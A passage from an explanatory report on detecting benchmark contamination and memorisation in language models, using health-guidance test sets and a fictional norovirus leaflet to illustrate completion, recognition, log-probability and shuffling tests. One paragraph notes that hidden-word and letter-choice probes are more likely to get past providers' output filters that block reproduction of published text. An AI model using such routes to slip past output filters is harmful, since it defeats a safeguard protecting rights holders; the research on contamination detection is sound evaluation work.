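The follow-up suggests that results depend a good deal on how strict the criterion is. The medium and large models had the guidance in the prompt, so they had little need to recall anything, and about 88% to 97% of their free-text answers were complete. But only 64% of the best model's answers met the criterion of adding nothing beyond the guidance. The two studies are not directly comparable, because the follow-up's judge checked each answer against a single passage. In the original study, omissions and contradictions appeared to be the main faults, and additions a lesser problem.

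Feldman and colleagues also compared their judge with two human reviewers on 100 answers. The judge agreed well with the reviewers on additions, with kappas of 0.64 and 0.71. Agreement was close to chance, at 0.06 and 0.17, on whether the answer was factually consistent with the guidance, which matters most to a patient. The two reviewers' agreement with each other was only 0.46.

The drop in score without answer options does not measure contamination. Both versions of the test ask about the same pages, so source exposure can raise both scores. Item contamination might raise the multiple-choice score more if a model had stored the correct option, but models with no contamination would also do worse without options. Humans also do worse. In the paper by Singh et al., accuracy fell by 39.4% for models and by 22.3% for humans. The drop also varies widely between models of similar size. On PubHealthBench,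 Gemma-3-12B lost 27 points and Phi-4-14B lost 47. A tendency to write longer or looser answers could produce that gap even if the training data were the same.

### Does an update make a question new?

Harris and colleagues find the high multiple-choice scores notable partly because 31% of the questions came from documents at least partly updated in 2024, after many of the models' training cut-offs. (Harris's blog post gives 31% as a share of the documents.) The scores could be read as evidence that the models were doing more than recalling old pages.

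A quick calculation shows how well they must have done on those questions. Suppose GPT-4.5 answered every question from the other 69% correctly. To reach its overall score of 92.5%, it would still have needed

(92.5 − 69) / 31 ≈ 76%

of the questions from updated documents, where blind guessing gives 14%. If it made any mistakes on the older documents, it must have done even better on the updated ones. So it either knew most of those answers or could work them out.

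The most likely reason is that most of the text in an updated document is old. The researchers note that a document's last revision may have been minor. A leaflet in which only the phone number changed in 2024 counts as updated, but Llama-3.3-70B was instructed not to ask about phone numbers, so no question would cover the change. Some updates may also have come before a model's cut-off, and others may have brought a page into line with advice that was already online elsewhere. The 31% is therefore an upper limit on the share of questions whose answers were new in 2024, and the real share could be far smaller.

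To find out how much a model relies on recall, a test builder can compare an archived copy of the source document from the end of 2023 with the current version and mark the questions whose answer changed or first appeared in between. If a model with an earlier training cut-off does much worse on those questions, much of its score on the rest came from recall. Tests built on documents newer than the cut-off, which a later section covers, start from the same comparison.

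### VaxEval and CitizenQuery-UK

Chen, Wass and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge*, describe VaxEval, a set of 1,886 multiple-choice questions about 14 vaccines in English, Spanish and Chinese. They began the English part with 1,083 questions and answers already published by bodies such as CDC and WHO. GPT-4 turned these into multiple-choice items with three wrong options each, and 918 remained after duplicates and faulty items were removed. Another 422 came from questionnaires in journal articles.

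Only the format and the wrong options of those 918 questions are new. Each original question appeared next to its answer on a public website, so item contamination was probable in VaxEval from the start. PubHealthBench's method is safer because its questions are written from passages of advice instead of existing questions.

The 13 models did better on items from health authorities than on items from questionnaires, where the odds of a correct answer were 0.48 times as high. A model with a 90% chance of answering an authority item correctly would have about an 81% chance on a questionnaire item. Contamination would produce such a gap, but so would harder or more awkward questions, and the journal questionnaires were often public too.

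CitizenQuery-UK is closer to PubHealthBench in method. ODI and its partners generated over 22,000 questions and answers from gov.uk pages on subjects from benefits to public health, and used them to test 11 models. They measured accuracy, answer length and how often models declined to answer. Models rarely declined when they lacked the information. Requiring shorter answers sometimes increased errors, so test builders can't simply use a word limit to fix the problem of long free-text answers.

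Generating questions in bulk can also produce many questions about the same document. PubHealthBench has about 12 per document. Exposure in training affects a whole document at once, so a model's answers to those 12 questions are not independent. Margins of error calculated as if they were independent will be too narrow.

### Familiar or just easy?

Several score patterns in these tests look like the effects of models having seen the source documents in training. On PubHealthBench, GPT-4.5 got 96.1% on guidance for the public and 91.5% on clinical guidance. When answering in free text, o1 got 86% and 71% respectively. Websites copy public advice widely, as the first section showed, while a clinical protocol may exist only in a single long PDF.

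Public advice is also easier to guess. Someone who has never read any guidance can work out that older people should keep cool in a heatwave, but not how many weeks to leave between two doses of a vaccine. Results by topic fit both explanations. Models did especially well on climate and health. They generally did worse on chemicals and toxicology, where, as Harris points out, some of the advice covers rare events and is probably scarce online.

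VaxEval has a similar pattern. Models averaged 90.5% on flu vaccines and 76.4% on dengue, which Chen and colleagues think is consistent with how much text about each vaccine is in training data. But the models got 85.3% on COVID-19 vaccines, hardly better than the 84.9% on malaria, even though far more has been written about COVID-19. Advice on COVID-19 vaccines changed repeatedly, so the extra text may also have contained more conflicting advice. Models also did better on common myths (93.0%) than on doses and schedules (82.5%), which often depend on age or medical history.

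*How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?* (Garg and Fetzer, 2025) tested whether seven models could judge 9,088 health claims as true or false. The models were most accurate on COVID-19 claims and on snippets from Fox News and the CDC, and least accurate on general health claims and on abstracts from Nature's website. Garg and Fetzer suggest that training data contains plenty of news text and little from paywalled journals. They also offer two rival explanations, that developers tuned models heavily on COVID-19 myths and that "The CDC says..." is easier to judge than an abstract full of qualified findings.

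Their regression cannot distinguish between these possibilities. It includes a separate term for every claim, and because a claim's source and topic are the same for every model, that term absorbs their effects, so the regression can compare only models, not sources. If most snippets from CDC are true, a model could also get most of them right by believing anything attributed to CDC, without knowing any of the facts. The claims come from a dataset published in 2020 that includes journalists' verdicts, so item contamination is possible throughout.

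To tell familiar questions from easy ones, a test builder needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on exposure. One option is to give models the multiple-choice options without the question. If they still do better on public guidance, the wrong options in those items are too obvious. Another is to have people answer without looking anything up. PubHealthBench's human results can't be used for this because the test-takers had search engines, and advice that many websites have copied is both easier to find and more likely to be in a training corpus. If people without search find public and clinical questions equally hard and models still do better on the public ones, exposure becomes the more plausible explanation.

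### Once the questions are public

VaxEval shows how soon a question set can become public. In November, Chen (2024) posted *benchmark vaccine knowledge dataset*, which appears to be an early version of VaxEval. It covers the same 14 vaccines and draws on the same two kinds of source. The file includes the health authorities' original questions and answers. For the questionnaire items, yellow highlighting marks the correct answer, and a crawler that saves only plain text would lose the highlighting.

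Chen and colleagues tested seven models in October 2024, before that file appeared, and six others in July 2025. The later group had 1.57 times the odds of a correct answer, but the difference should not be attributed to the file. GPT-4o, which had the highest overall score of all 13 models (90.3%), was in the earlier group, and one model in the later group, GLM-4, came out in June 2024, months before the upload. Still, any model trained after November 2024 may have seen the questions.

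The same applies to PubHealthBench, which has been public since 2025. Warner and colleagues ran it on models released since then, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It was the easiest of the benchmarks in their suite that have fixed right answers, with an average score of 83.1%. Their 61 models include many small ones that pull the average down, so the strongest models must score well above it, close to the maximum. At that level, the test is no longer much use for comparing their knowledge of the guidance.

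Their work also shows how a test can end up in training without anyone intending to cheat. They packaged all 30 benchmarks, including PubHealthBench, in a format that software for training models by trial and reward can use directly. They recommend only the eight benchmarks with separate training questions for this kind of training. PubHealthBench is not one of them, but its questions and answers could now easily be used for training anyway. Anyone reporting a PubHealthBench score for a model from late 2025 or after should compare the date that model's training ended, including any later rounds, with the test's release date.

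## Asking the model to reproduce or recognise the text

Corpus searches and dates show which documents a model could have trained on. A test builder can check what the model stored by giving it the start of a document and asking for the rest, or by testing whether it can tell the real wording from a close imitation. Clear success is evidence of memorisation, and therefore of source exposure, but failure shows much less. Models store little of their training text word for word, and chat models sometimes don't output text they could reproduce.

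### Completing the norovirus leaflet

In a completion test, the test builder cuts a document in two, gives the model the first part and asks it to continue word for word. The test builder then compares the continuation with the second part. Temperature, a setting that controls how much the output varies, should be zero so that others can repeat the test.

Suppose the first part of the fictional norovirus leaflet ends at "Stay at home until 48 hours after your symptoms stop." The withheld part is:

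> Do not cook for anyone else during this time. Wash your hands with soap and water, because alcohol gel does not kill the virus. Drink plenty of fluids. If you are worried, call NHS 111.

A model might continue like this:

> Do not prepare food for others during this time. Wash your hands with soap and water, as alcohol gel does not kill norovirus. Drink plenty of fluids. If you are worried, call NHS 111.

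There are three common ways to score the match:

- The longest shared run is eleven words, from "Drink plenty of fluids" to "NHS 111".
- For n-gram overlap with n = 8, the withheld part has 28 runs of eight words, and 7 of them (25%) also appear in the continuation.
- Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Here it is seven words, which gives a similarity of 1 − 7/35 = 80%. Many programs count characters instead.

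The leaflet is fictional, so no model can have memorised it. A model trained on enough other pages about norovirus could still produce every matching phrase and get these scores, which look like memorisation.

Health leaflets share stock wording, so a model may match part of a leaflet it has never seen. The test therefore needs control documents, such as drafts of norovirus leaflets that a hospital never put online. The test builder gives the model the openings of both the public leaflets and the controls, then finds the longest run of words that each continuation shares with the original. If that run averages nine words for the public leaflets and eight for the controls, stock wording explains nearly all of the overlap. Odd wording, such as the repeated "using" in one government leaflet, is better evidence of memorisation when the model reproduces it.

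### A cheaper control and its weakness

A test builder who has no leaflets that the model hasn't seen can also score each continuation against a different document of the same kind. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used this control in *EarlyDx* for a diagnosis test built from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records whose text circulates widely. They cut radiology reports halfway through the findings, asked three models to continue them, and compared each continuation with the real ending and with a random report.

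| Model | Longest run, real ending (tokens) | Longest run, random report (tokens) | Exact 10-token matches, real ending | Exact 10-token matches, random report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-550B | 2.9 | 1.6 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 3.2% | 0% |

Radiologists reuse many template phrases. A phrase that appears in most reports will match the random report about as often as the real ending, so the control accounts for it. The remaining evidence was weak because the longest single run was twelve tokens, which could still be template wording, and the samples for the two commercial models were small. Li and colleagues concluded that they could neither establish memorisation nor rule out exposure for those two models.

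The control is also biased, because the real ending is about the same scan as the opening and the random report usually isn't. A sensible continuation of a chest scan report will match that report's ending better than it matches a report on someone's knee, even if the model has never seen either. This may be why Nemotron's longest runs also exceeded the control. The bias could be worse with leaflets. A random leaflet on asthma would control for "call NHS 111" but not for "alcohol gel does not kill", so the comparison document should be another norovirus leaflet.

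### Meditron and its clinical guidelines

The best evidence that models can memorise health guidance comes from Meditron, whose training texts are public. Its developers further trained Llama 2, a general model, on medical research and 46,000 clinical guidelines from 16 organisations. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) gave Meditron the first 50 tokens of texts from this training data and let it write up to 500 more. Their main measure, the 30-token memorisation ratio, is the share of continuations that reproduce at least 30 consecutive tokens (roughly 20 to 25 words) of the original. They also calculated a stricter 50-token ratio.

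| Model, on clinical guidelines | 30-token ratio | 50-token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 1.23% | 0.55% |
| Meditron-7B | 10.48% | 8.85% |
| Meditron-70B | 21.78% | 14.35% |

Meditron-7B is a further-trained version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and both models received the same prompts. Both ratios would be higher if guideline language is easy to predict or if Llama 2 had already trained on some of the guidelines. The gap of about nine points therefore isolates the effect of the further training.

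When the researchers read 400 of the 50-token matches from the guidelines, 192 were the same disclaimer from WikiDoc, a medical reference site, so the match rate does not measure how much medical advice was memorised. Taking the same share off Meditron-7B's 8.85% leaves about 4.6%, still some eight times Llama 2's figure. Other matches did contain useful material, such as instructions for taking medicines.

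The study also used looser measures that allow gaps or different wording. These flagged up to twice as many passages as possibly memorised, but separated the models less well. On ROUGE-L, which counts words that appear in the same order even with others in between, Meditron-7B scored 0.279 and Llama 2 scored 0.200. For leaflets full of standard advice, a long exact match is safer evidence of memorisation than a loose one.

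Meditron's developers had also trained it on 16.1 million research abstracts, but its 30-token ratio on abstracts was 0.50%, about the same as Llama 2's 0.51%. Li and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 may have trained on the abstracts too. Even so, Meditron was known to have trained on them and reproduced a 30-token run in only one continuation in 200, so a test builder who relied on completion alone would have missed nearly all of the exposure.

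In the study, most of Meditron-7B's matches on guidelines came in the first 100 tokens of its answer, so a test has little need to generate longer continuations. Longer prompts generally produced more memorised text, so the results should include the prompt length.

The guideline figures are not an estimate for current chatbots. Meditron's developers trained it on a concentrated body of medical text, whereas a leaflet in a general model's training data is mixed in with trillions of other tokens.

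### Completing test questions

The same method can reveal item contamination if the text is a test question. In *MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) checked questions from eight medical tests with MELD (memorization effects Levenshtein detector). MELD gives the model the first half of a question, without the answer options, and measures the edit distance between the model's continuation and the real second half.

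OpenAI's models had median similarities of 20% to 25%. Several open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, scored much higher, and some reproduced question text from two general tests, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, with over 95% of characters correct. Shao and colleagues describe MELD as having high precision but unknown recall, meaning that a match strongly suggests memorisation, but nobody knows how many memorised questions the method misses.

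The precision depends on the similarity threshold the researcher chooses. A manual review of high-scoring questions in two of the medical tests attributed some of the scores to shared medical terms. Coincidence is unlikely at 95% similarity over a long question but quite possible at 60%, given that the invented norovirus continuation reached 80%, though that was measured by words instead of characters.

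The unknown recall also affects the choice of models. The team based its main comparisons on OpenAI models because their low scores suggested the least contamination, but a model that has memorised a question and refuses to reproduce it would also score low.

Checking for long exact matches can miss memorised questions even when a model does answer, because many questions are short. Li, Qian and colleagues removed answer options from questions in MedQA, a US medical licensing test, and asked models to supply them. Med-Llama-3-8B, after further training on MedQA questions, regenerated 15% of the missing options, compared with 6.5% for Llama 3. Its 30-token ratio was 4.2%, compared with 3.1% for Llama 3. Comparison with a model that hasn't had this training is essential because some wrong options are easy to guess. For example, gpt-oss-20B supplied 14% of the missing options before the researchers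 gave it any extra training.

### Picking out the original

A recognition test can reveal memorised text that a completion test misses, just as people may recognise a quotation they couldn't recite. In *Data Contamination Quiz*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2025) give the model five options: the original passage, three versions in which GPT-4 has replaced some words with synonyms, and "none of these". For the leaflet, "Stay at home until 48 hours after your symptoms stop" might appear beside "Remain at home until 48 hours after your symptoms end". Both give the same advice, so knowing the 48-hour rule doesn't help the model pick the original.

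Models tend to choose certain positions in a list, which would distort the result, so the researchers first give a quiz that contains only reworded passages. On 100 passages from a news dataset, GPT-4 chose option A 29 times and "none of these" 71 times, and never chose B, C or D. They then put the originals in each of the positions it had chosen least. When the originals were at B, GPT-4 chose B 88 times.

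They report the highest score from these positions as the maximum level of contamination. The minimum corrects that score for chance:

minimum = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of originals the model picked and pₑ is how often it picked the same position when no original was there. In this example pₑ is zero, so both figures are 88%.

To validate the quiz, Golchin and Surdeanu trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 items from each of two new datasets. The quiz's maximum contamination estimates were 70% to 87% when every quiz item came from those 1,000, and 2% to 5% when none did. A completion test detected at most 1% in any condition. The quiz is clearly more sensitive, although text from recent extra training is probably easier to recognise than a web page from the main training.

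GPT-4's maximum scores on the same quiz were 51% to 95% across seven public datasets. These scores are harder to interpret because the controlled trial did not include GPT-4. GPT-4 had also written the reworded passages, so it may have picked the passage that didn't look like its own editing.

Health leaflets usually use the most common wording, so a model may prefer "Wash your hands" to "Cleanse your hands" without having seen the leaflet. A quiz that asks the model to choose between the original wording and a paraphrase therefore needs control leaflets as much as a completion test does.

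Another approach is to hide a single word and ask the model to restore it. Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, used BERT, a small older model, to find words that are hard to guess from context. They counted a passage of fiction as memorised if the model being tested restored at least two of these words. About half the passages came from well-known books and the rest from books too new for the models to have trained on. About 82% of the passages this method flagged for GPT-4 came from the well-known books, compared with 57% of those flagged by a completion test. On news articles, however, hidden words worked better for GPT-4 and completion worked better for GPT-3.5. A plainly written leaflet may also have hardly any words that are hard to guess.

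### Reading the log-probabilities

Membership inference uses a model's log-probabilities to judge whether a text was in its training data. The simplest version averages the log-probability over the text's tokens and flags texts above a threshold. Many papers report the same information as perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−log P / n),

where n is the number of tokens. An average log-probability of −1.6 gives a perplexity of about 5. Lower perplexity means that the text surprises the model less.

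Low perplexity can also mean that a text is simply repetitive. A common correction, which dates from 2021, uses a ratio to combine perplexity with how much zlib, an ordinary file compression program, can compress the text. Zlib shortens a text by exploiting repetition within that text alone, so a text that has low perplexity but compresses poorly may have been memorised.

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, applied this ratio to BrainBench, a test of whether models can tell a real research abstract from one with altered results. They found no sign that models had memorised the abstracts, but did find signs of memorisation for the Gettysburg Address, which many websites reproduce. However, for models with known training data, the ratios of texts inside and outside that data overlapped heavily, so the ratio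 could not pick out a paper that the model had probably processed once.

The ratio doesn't correct for stock wording shared between documents, which is the main problem with leaflets. "Wash your hands with soap and water" appears only once in the norovirus leaflet, so zlib can't shorten it much.

### How reliable is detection?

Researchers usually measure how well these methods work with a score called the AUC. It is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen text from the training data as more likely to be in that data than a randomly chosen text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

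Many pre-2025 tests compared texts from before a model's cut-off with newer ones. WikiMIA, for example, used old and new Wikipedia articles. Later analyses found that clues such as dates could separate the two groups without using the model, so good results on WikiMIA proved little.

The Hubble models avoid this problem. In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted each text into the corpus a randomly assigned number of times, including zero, and then trained the models. This table gives the AUC for their largest model, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens.

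| Text and method | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from little-read books, log-probability alone | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Passages from little-read books, best of four methods | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MMLU questions, log-probability alone | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MMLU questions, best of four methods | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

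A leaflet on one council's website would be almost undetectable at these rates, while an NHS page with dozens of identical copies might be easy to detect. These copy counts do not transfer directly to commercial models. Wei and colleagues found that memorisation of the same text weakens as the corpus grows and strengthens as the model grows. They also found that the finished model had not retained texts inserted only in the first quarter of training. Many developers also remove duplicate pages before training.

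Log-probabilities revealed memorisation at fewer copies than completion did. In a Hubble model trained on a smaller corpus, Wikipedia passages with four copies in the corpus had significantly higher log-probabilities than unseen passages, but a difference in word-for-word reproduction appeared only at 16 copies.

In another Hubble experiment, which is closer to how health advice spreads online, models trained on differently worded versions of the same invented biographies could still supply the personal details. At high numbers of copies, the larger model trained on these versions recalled the details better from a name alone than one trained on exact duplicates. Likewise, a model could learn the 48-hour rule thoroughly from reworded leaflets and still fail every test for the wording of any one leaflet.

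More recent methods have not solved the problem. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods on the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public. It matched texts inside and outside that data for wording and, where possible, date and quality. The best method had an average AUC of 0.68. The compression ratio did best among the methods that need no labelled examples, but it averaged only 0.59 on text from the main round of training, where a web leaflet would most likely be.

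When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42. A test builder who compares old leaflets with controls from 2026 risks the same mismatch, because newer leaflets may mention new vaccines or follow a new house style. As a safeguard worth copying, the researchers trained a simple classifier to separate the groups using only the words in each text, without access to the language model. It scored 0.50, no better than guessing. If such a classifier can separate the public leaflets from the controls, the controls need replacing.

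Pooling documents makes a weak signal easier to detect. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) describes methods that add up the signals across a collection and compare the total with that of an unseen collection. If the AUC for single leaflets is 0.60 and the scores follow a normal distribution, the averages for 100 exposed leaflets and 100 controls would differ by about 2.5 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. This is evidence about the collection as a whole, but it doesn't identify which leaflets the model has seen. Leaflets that share sentences also provide less evidence than the same number of independent texts.

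Even a perfect method would need a definition of what counts as being in the training data. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) cites an argument that membership can be "blurry" for natural language. If a corpus contains the poster that says "two days" but not the government leaflet that says "2 days", it's debatable whether the leaflet was in the training data.

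### What each test needs

| Test | Access to the model | What can imitate memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Completion, including MELD | Written answers | Stock wording |
| Missing answer options or hidden words | Written answers | Guessing from context |
| Choosing the original | One-letter answers | A preference for common wording or for certain positions |
| Log-probability and compression ratio | The log-probability of every token in the document | Differences in date, topic or style from the controls |

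The first three work through a chat interface. The last usually requires a model that the test builder can download, as Luo and colleagues stress when discussing their own results. Some commercial services return log-probabilities for the tokens a model generates, but the test needs them for the leaflet's own tokens. Tests that compare a document's original sentence order with a shuffled one have the same requirement.

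### When a model holds back what it has stored

Before chat training, a language model continues the text it is given. Chat training teaches it to respond to requests, so a chat model given half a leaflet may summarise it, offer advice or refuse instead of continuing it. The provider may also run an output filter that blocks long passages of published text. In each case the completion score is low, even if the model has memorised the leaflet.

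In a lawsuit, the New York Times presented 100 articles that GPT-4 had allegedly reproduced almost word for word. Ravichander and colleagues found that by May 2024 the prompts from the lawsuit no longer produced exact copies, and they suspect that further training or output filters were the reason. Tests that ask the model to restore a hidden word or choose a letter involve much less protected text, so they are more likely to get past a filter.

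A model can still reproduce memorised text after further training. Li, Qian and colleagues compared the guideline passages that Meditron-7B reproduced before and after they trained it on medical exam questions. With 50-token prompts, 72% of the passages reproduced at either stage were reproduced at both.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, may make contamination harder to detect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that more training steps conceal the evidence better. The change was small for some detection methods. One that looks for unusually similar answers fell from an AUC of 0.56, already close to the 0.5 expected by chance, to 0.53 after 156 steps. Another, which uses a reference for comparison, still had an AUC of 0.88 after 64 steps. The test questions were mostly about mathematics and science,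 and the effect could differ for health leaflets.

If the developer has released a version of the model from before chat training, that version is better for testing whether text is stored, though the result may not show what the chat version will reproduce. Results for a chat model need a separate column for refusals. The test should also include a text that the model has almost certainly memorised, such as the Gettysburg Address. If the model won't continue that either, its failure to continue a leaflet doesn't show whether it has stored the leaflet.

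## Shuffling the order of sentences

A model that has memorised a leaflet should assign it a higher probability in its published order than with its sentences shuffled. So should a model that has never processed the leaflet, because the published order makes sense and a random one usually doesn't. A shuffling test has to separate the effect of memorisation from the effect of coherence, which is fairly easy with a list of test questions but much harder with a leaflet.

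Researchers shuffle four kinds of material:

| Shuffled material | What it can reveal | What a memorising model should do | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in a test file | Item contamination | Give the file a higher log-probability in its released order | The log-probability of every token in the file |
| Answer options in a question | Item contamination | Give the released order the highest log-probability, or lose accuracy when the options move | Log-probabilities, or one-letter answers for the accuracy version |
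| Sentences in a document | Memorisation of the document | Lose more log-probability than it does on control documents | The log-probability of every token in the document |
| Sentences in a page supplied for an open-book question | Whether the model's answers depend on the page | Lose either more accuracy than on control pages or less | Written answers |

### A test file in its released order

Order-based testing began with files of questions. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) relied on exchangeability. A set of questions is exchangeable if every order was equally likely when someone made the file. A model that never trained on the file should then not systematically favour the released order. A model that did train on it may have learned which question follows which, and so give the released order a higher log-probability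 than shuffled versions.

To run the test, a tester joins the questions into one long text, records its log-probability, and does the same with the questions in many random orders. The p-value is

p = (1 + shuffles scoring at least as high as the original) / (1 + all shuffles).

If none of 99 shuffles reaches the original's score, p is 1/100, or 0.01. If four of them reach it, p is 0.05. The original is treated as one more possible order, which adds one to both the number of shuffles that reach its score and the total number of shuffles, so p can never be zero. When the file is exchangeable and the model has not seen it, p is 0.05 or lower no more than 5% of the time, however good the model is at predicting text. Completion tests do not guarantee this limit on false positives.

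Very small p-values require many shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also devised a version of the test that takes less computation. It divides the file into consecutive chunks and shuffles the questions within each one. For each chunk, the tester subtracts the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from the log-probability of the original order. The tester then uses a t-test to check whether the average difference across chunks is above zero. With files of 1,000 questions, 10 to 20 chunks worked best, and more than about 25 shuffles per chunk added little.

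To check the method, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets. The version that needs less computation detected all seven sets that appeared ten or more times in the training data and none of the three that appeared once. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies. But the training data had only 20 billion tokens, so four copies may be too few in a commercial model's much larger corpus.

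Real test files are not always exchangeable. Oren and colleagues checked for this by running the test on BioMedLM, which was trained only on medical research from PubMed and should have no memory of general test files, and on GPT-2, which is older than the multi-subject exam MMLU. They left out 14 of MMLU's 57 files because the test flagged one of these two models on them. The order of questions in those files was probably predictable for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

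A question bank built from public health documents can easily have the same fault. Some banks, such as PubHealthBench, have several questions per document. If the file lists these together, one question about norovirus makes another more likely to follow, so any competent model will favour the released order. Test builders can prevent this by shuffling the questions before release. Oren and colleagues recommend doing so and recording it in the documentation.

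The closest health application of the test also used question files. In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) tested models that answer questions about medical images, using 10,000 shuffles for each file. On PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, one model clearly favoured the released order (p = 0.002). So did BLIP-2 (p = 0.0016), an older general model that is very unlikely to have trained on medical test sets. Xu, Wu and Ryu attribute both results to the way the file groups questions by source slide. That explanation is uncertain because a second older model showed no such preference (p = 1.00), but the BLIP-2 result alone is a good reason not to treat the first model's p-value as proof of contamination.

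One result did pass the researchers' checks. Qwen2.5-VL assigned a higher probability to the released order of SLAKE, another medical image test, than to shuffled orders (p = 0.0005), and neither older model did. The researchers had tried 27 combinations of model and test set, so some low p-values were likely to occur by chance. Multiplying the p-value by 27, a standard correction, gives 0.0135, which is still below 0.05.

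### Contamination that the test missed

The guarantee limits false alarms, but the test can still miss contamination. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained two open models on three test sets, using either the English originals or translations into one of seven languages. The dataset-order test flagged three of the 48 contaminated models. Two of the models it missed, with p-values of 0.34 and 0.59, scored about 98% on MMLU, up from 64% and 60% before the extra training.

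These models may have learned the questions but not their order. Training programs commonly shuffle examples, so a model can process every question in a file without processing any two neighbouring questions together.

The test flagged only one of the 42 models trained on translations, fewer than the two or so false alarms expected by chance. Yet training on translations raised scores on the English tests. LLaMA 3 went from 63.8% to 80.6% on English MMLU after training on a Spanish version. A model could also learn health advice from MedlinePlus's Spanish pages and use it to answer questions about the English ones, and a test of the English sentence order would probably miss this.

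Samuel, Zhou and Zou (2025), in *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models*, trained LLaMA-2-70B on all or part of six test sets, after replacing the original answers with worked reasoning. The order test gave a p-value below 0.05 for only one of the six. For MMLU, which they had included in full, the p-value was 0.81. For a set of hard reasoning tasks, the p-value rose from 0.00 before training to 0.10 afterwards, although training should lower it. To save computing time, they tested only 100 questions per set, about a tenth of the number used in most of the original validation, which made the test less likely to detect contamination.

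The order test needs log-probabilities, so it could not be run on GPT-4 or Claude 3. An alternative for such models is a quiz in which the model sees one question from a file and picks which of four others came next. LLaMA-2 scored 24% on MMLU, no better than the 25% expected from guessing, even after training on the whole set. GPT-4 scored over 80% on a set of film reviews, but a model could do that without remembering the file if all the negative reviews came before the positive ones.

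A tester could adapt the quiz to leaflets by asking which of four sentences comes next. A model could often work that out from the meaning, so the quiz would also need control leaflets.

### Moving the answer options

Another test checks questions one at a time. Ni, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need*, calculate a question's log-probability for every possible order of its answer options. If the released order has the highest log-probability, they count the question as leaked.

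Four options have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, so the released order would rank first by chance for about 4% of questions if every order were equally likely to do so. But options often have a natural order. A question about norovirus might list "24 hours, 48 hours, 72 hours", and a model could assign that sequence a higher probability without having seen the question. The method also requires much more computation as options are added, since the seven options in a PubHealthBench question can appear in 5,040 orders.

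In *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) tested this method on contamination they had planted. For each experiment they chose 600 questions that a model had answered wrongly and assigned unusually low probability, then trained the model on 300 of them for ten passes. They measured success with F1, which combines the share of flagged questions that were in the training data with the share of training questions that the method flagged. F1 ranged from 78% to 96% across four models and two test sets.

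Those figures are less impressive than they look. Half the questions were in the training data, so flagging every question would give an F1 of 67%. Ten training passes also expose a model to the questions more heavily than one copy on the web would.

Testing half of the possible orders worked about as well as testing all of them. A version that scores only two options at a time did better in most settings, with F1 between 83% and 97%. For a PubHealthBench question, it would need 7 × 6 = 42 calculations instead of 5,040.

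When log-probabilities are unavailable, a tester can reorder the answer options and see whether accuracy falls, since a model may have memorised "B" as the answer. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) reports results from rotating the options in a test for models that read images. Two clean models lost 11.7 and 6.1 points. One contaminated version of the first gained 1.2 points. Some contaminated versions of the second lost hardly more than the clean one, although others lost up to 40. A model that has memorised the text of the right answer as well as its letter can find that answer in any position.

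Both versions test for item contamination. A model could have memorised every leaflet used to write a new set of questions and still show no preference for any order of the options.

### Why the guarantee fails for a leaflet

Applying the dataset-order test directly to the sentences of a leaflet would produce false alarms almost every time. Here is one possible shuffle of the norovirus leaflet:

> Do not cook for anyone else during this time. Drink plenty of fluids. It spreads easily between people and through contact with taps, toilets and door handles. If you are worried, call NHS 111. Norovirus is a stomach bug that causes vomiting and diarrhoea. Wash your hands with soap and water, because alcohol gel does not kill the virus. Most people feel better within three days. Stay at home until 48 hours after your symptoms stop.

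"During this time" now refers to nothing, and "it" seems to refer to fluids. The definition of norovirus comes fifth. A competent model will assign a lower probability to this version, and to nearly every other shuffle, than to the original. If the original is more probable than all 99 shuffles, the formula gives p = 0.01, which would be a false alarm because the leaflet is fictional.

The formula still gives a p-value, but its assumption of exchangeability doesn't hold. The leaflet's sentences were never equally likely to appear in any order, because the writer arranged them to help the reader. A low p-value may therefore reflect the leaflet's coherence rather than contamination.

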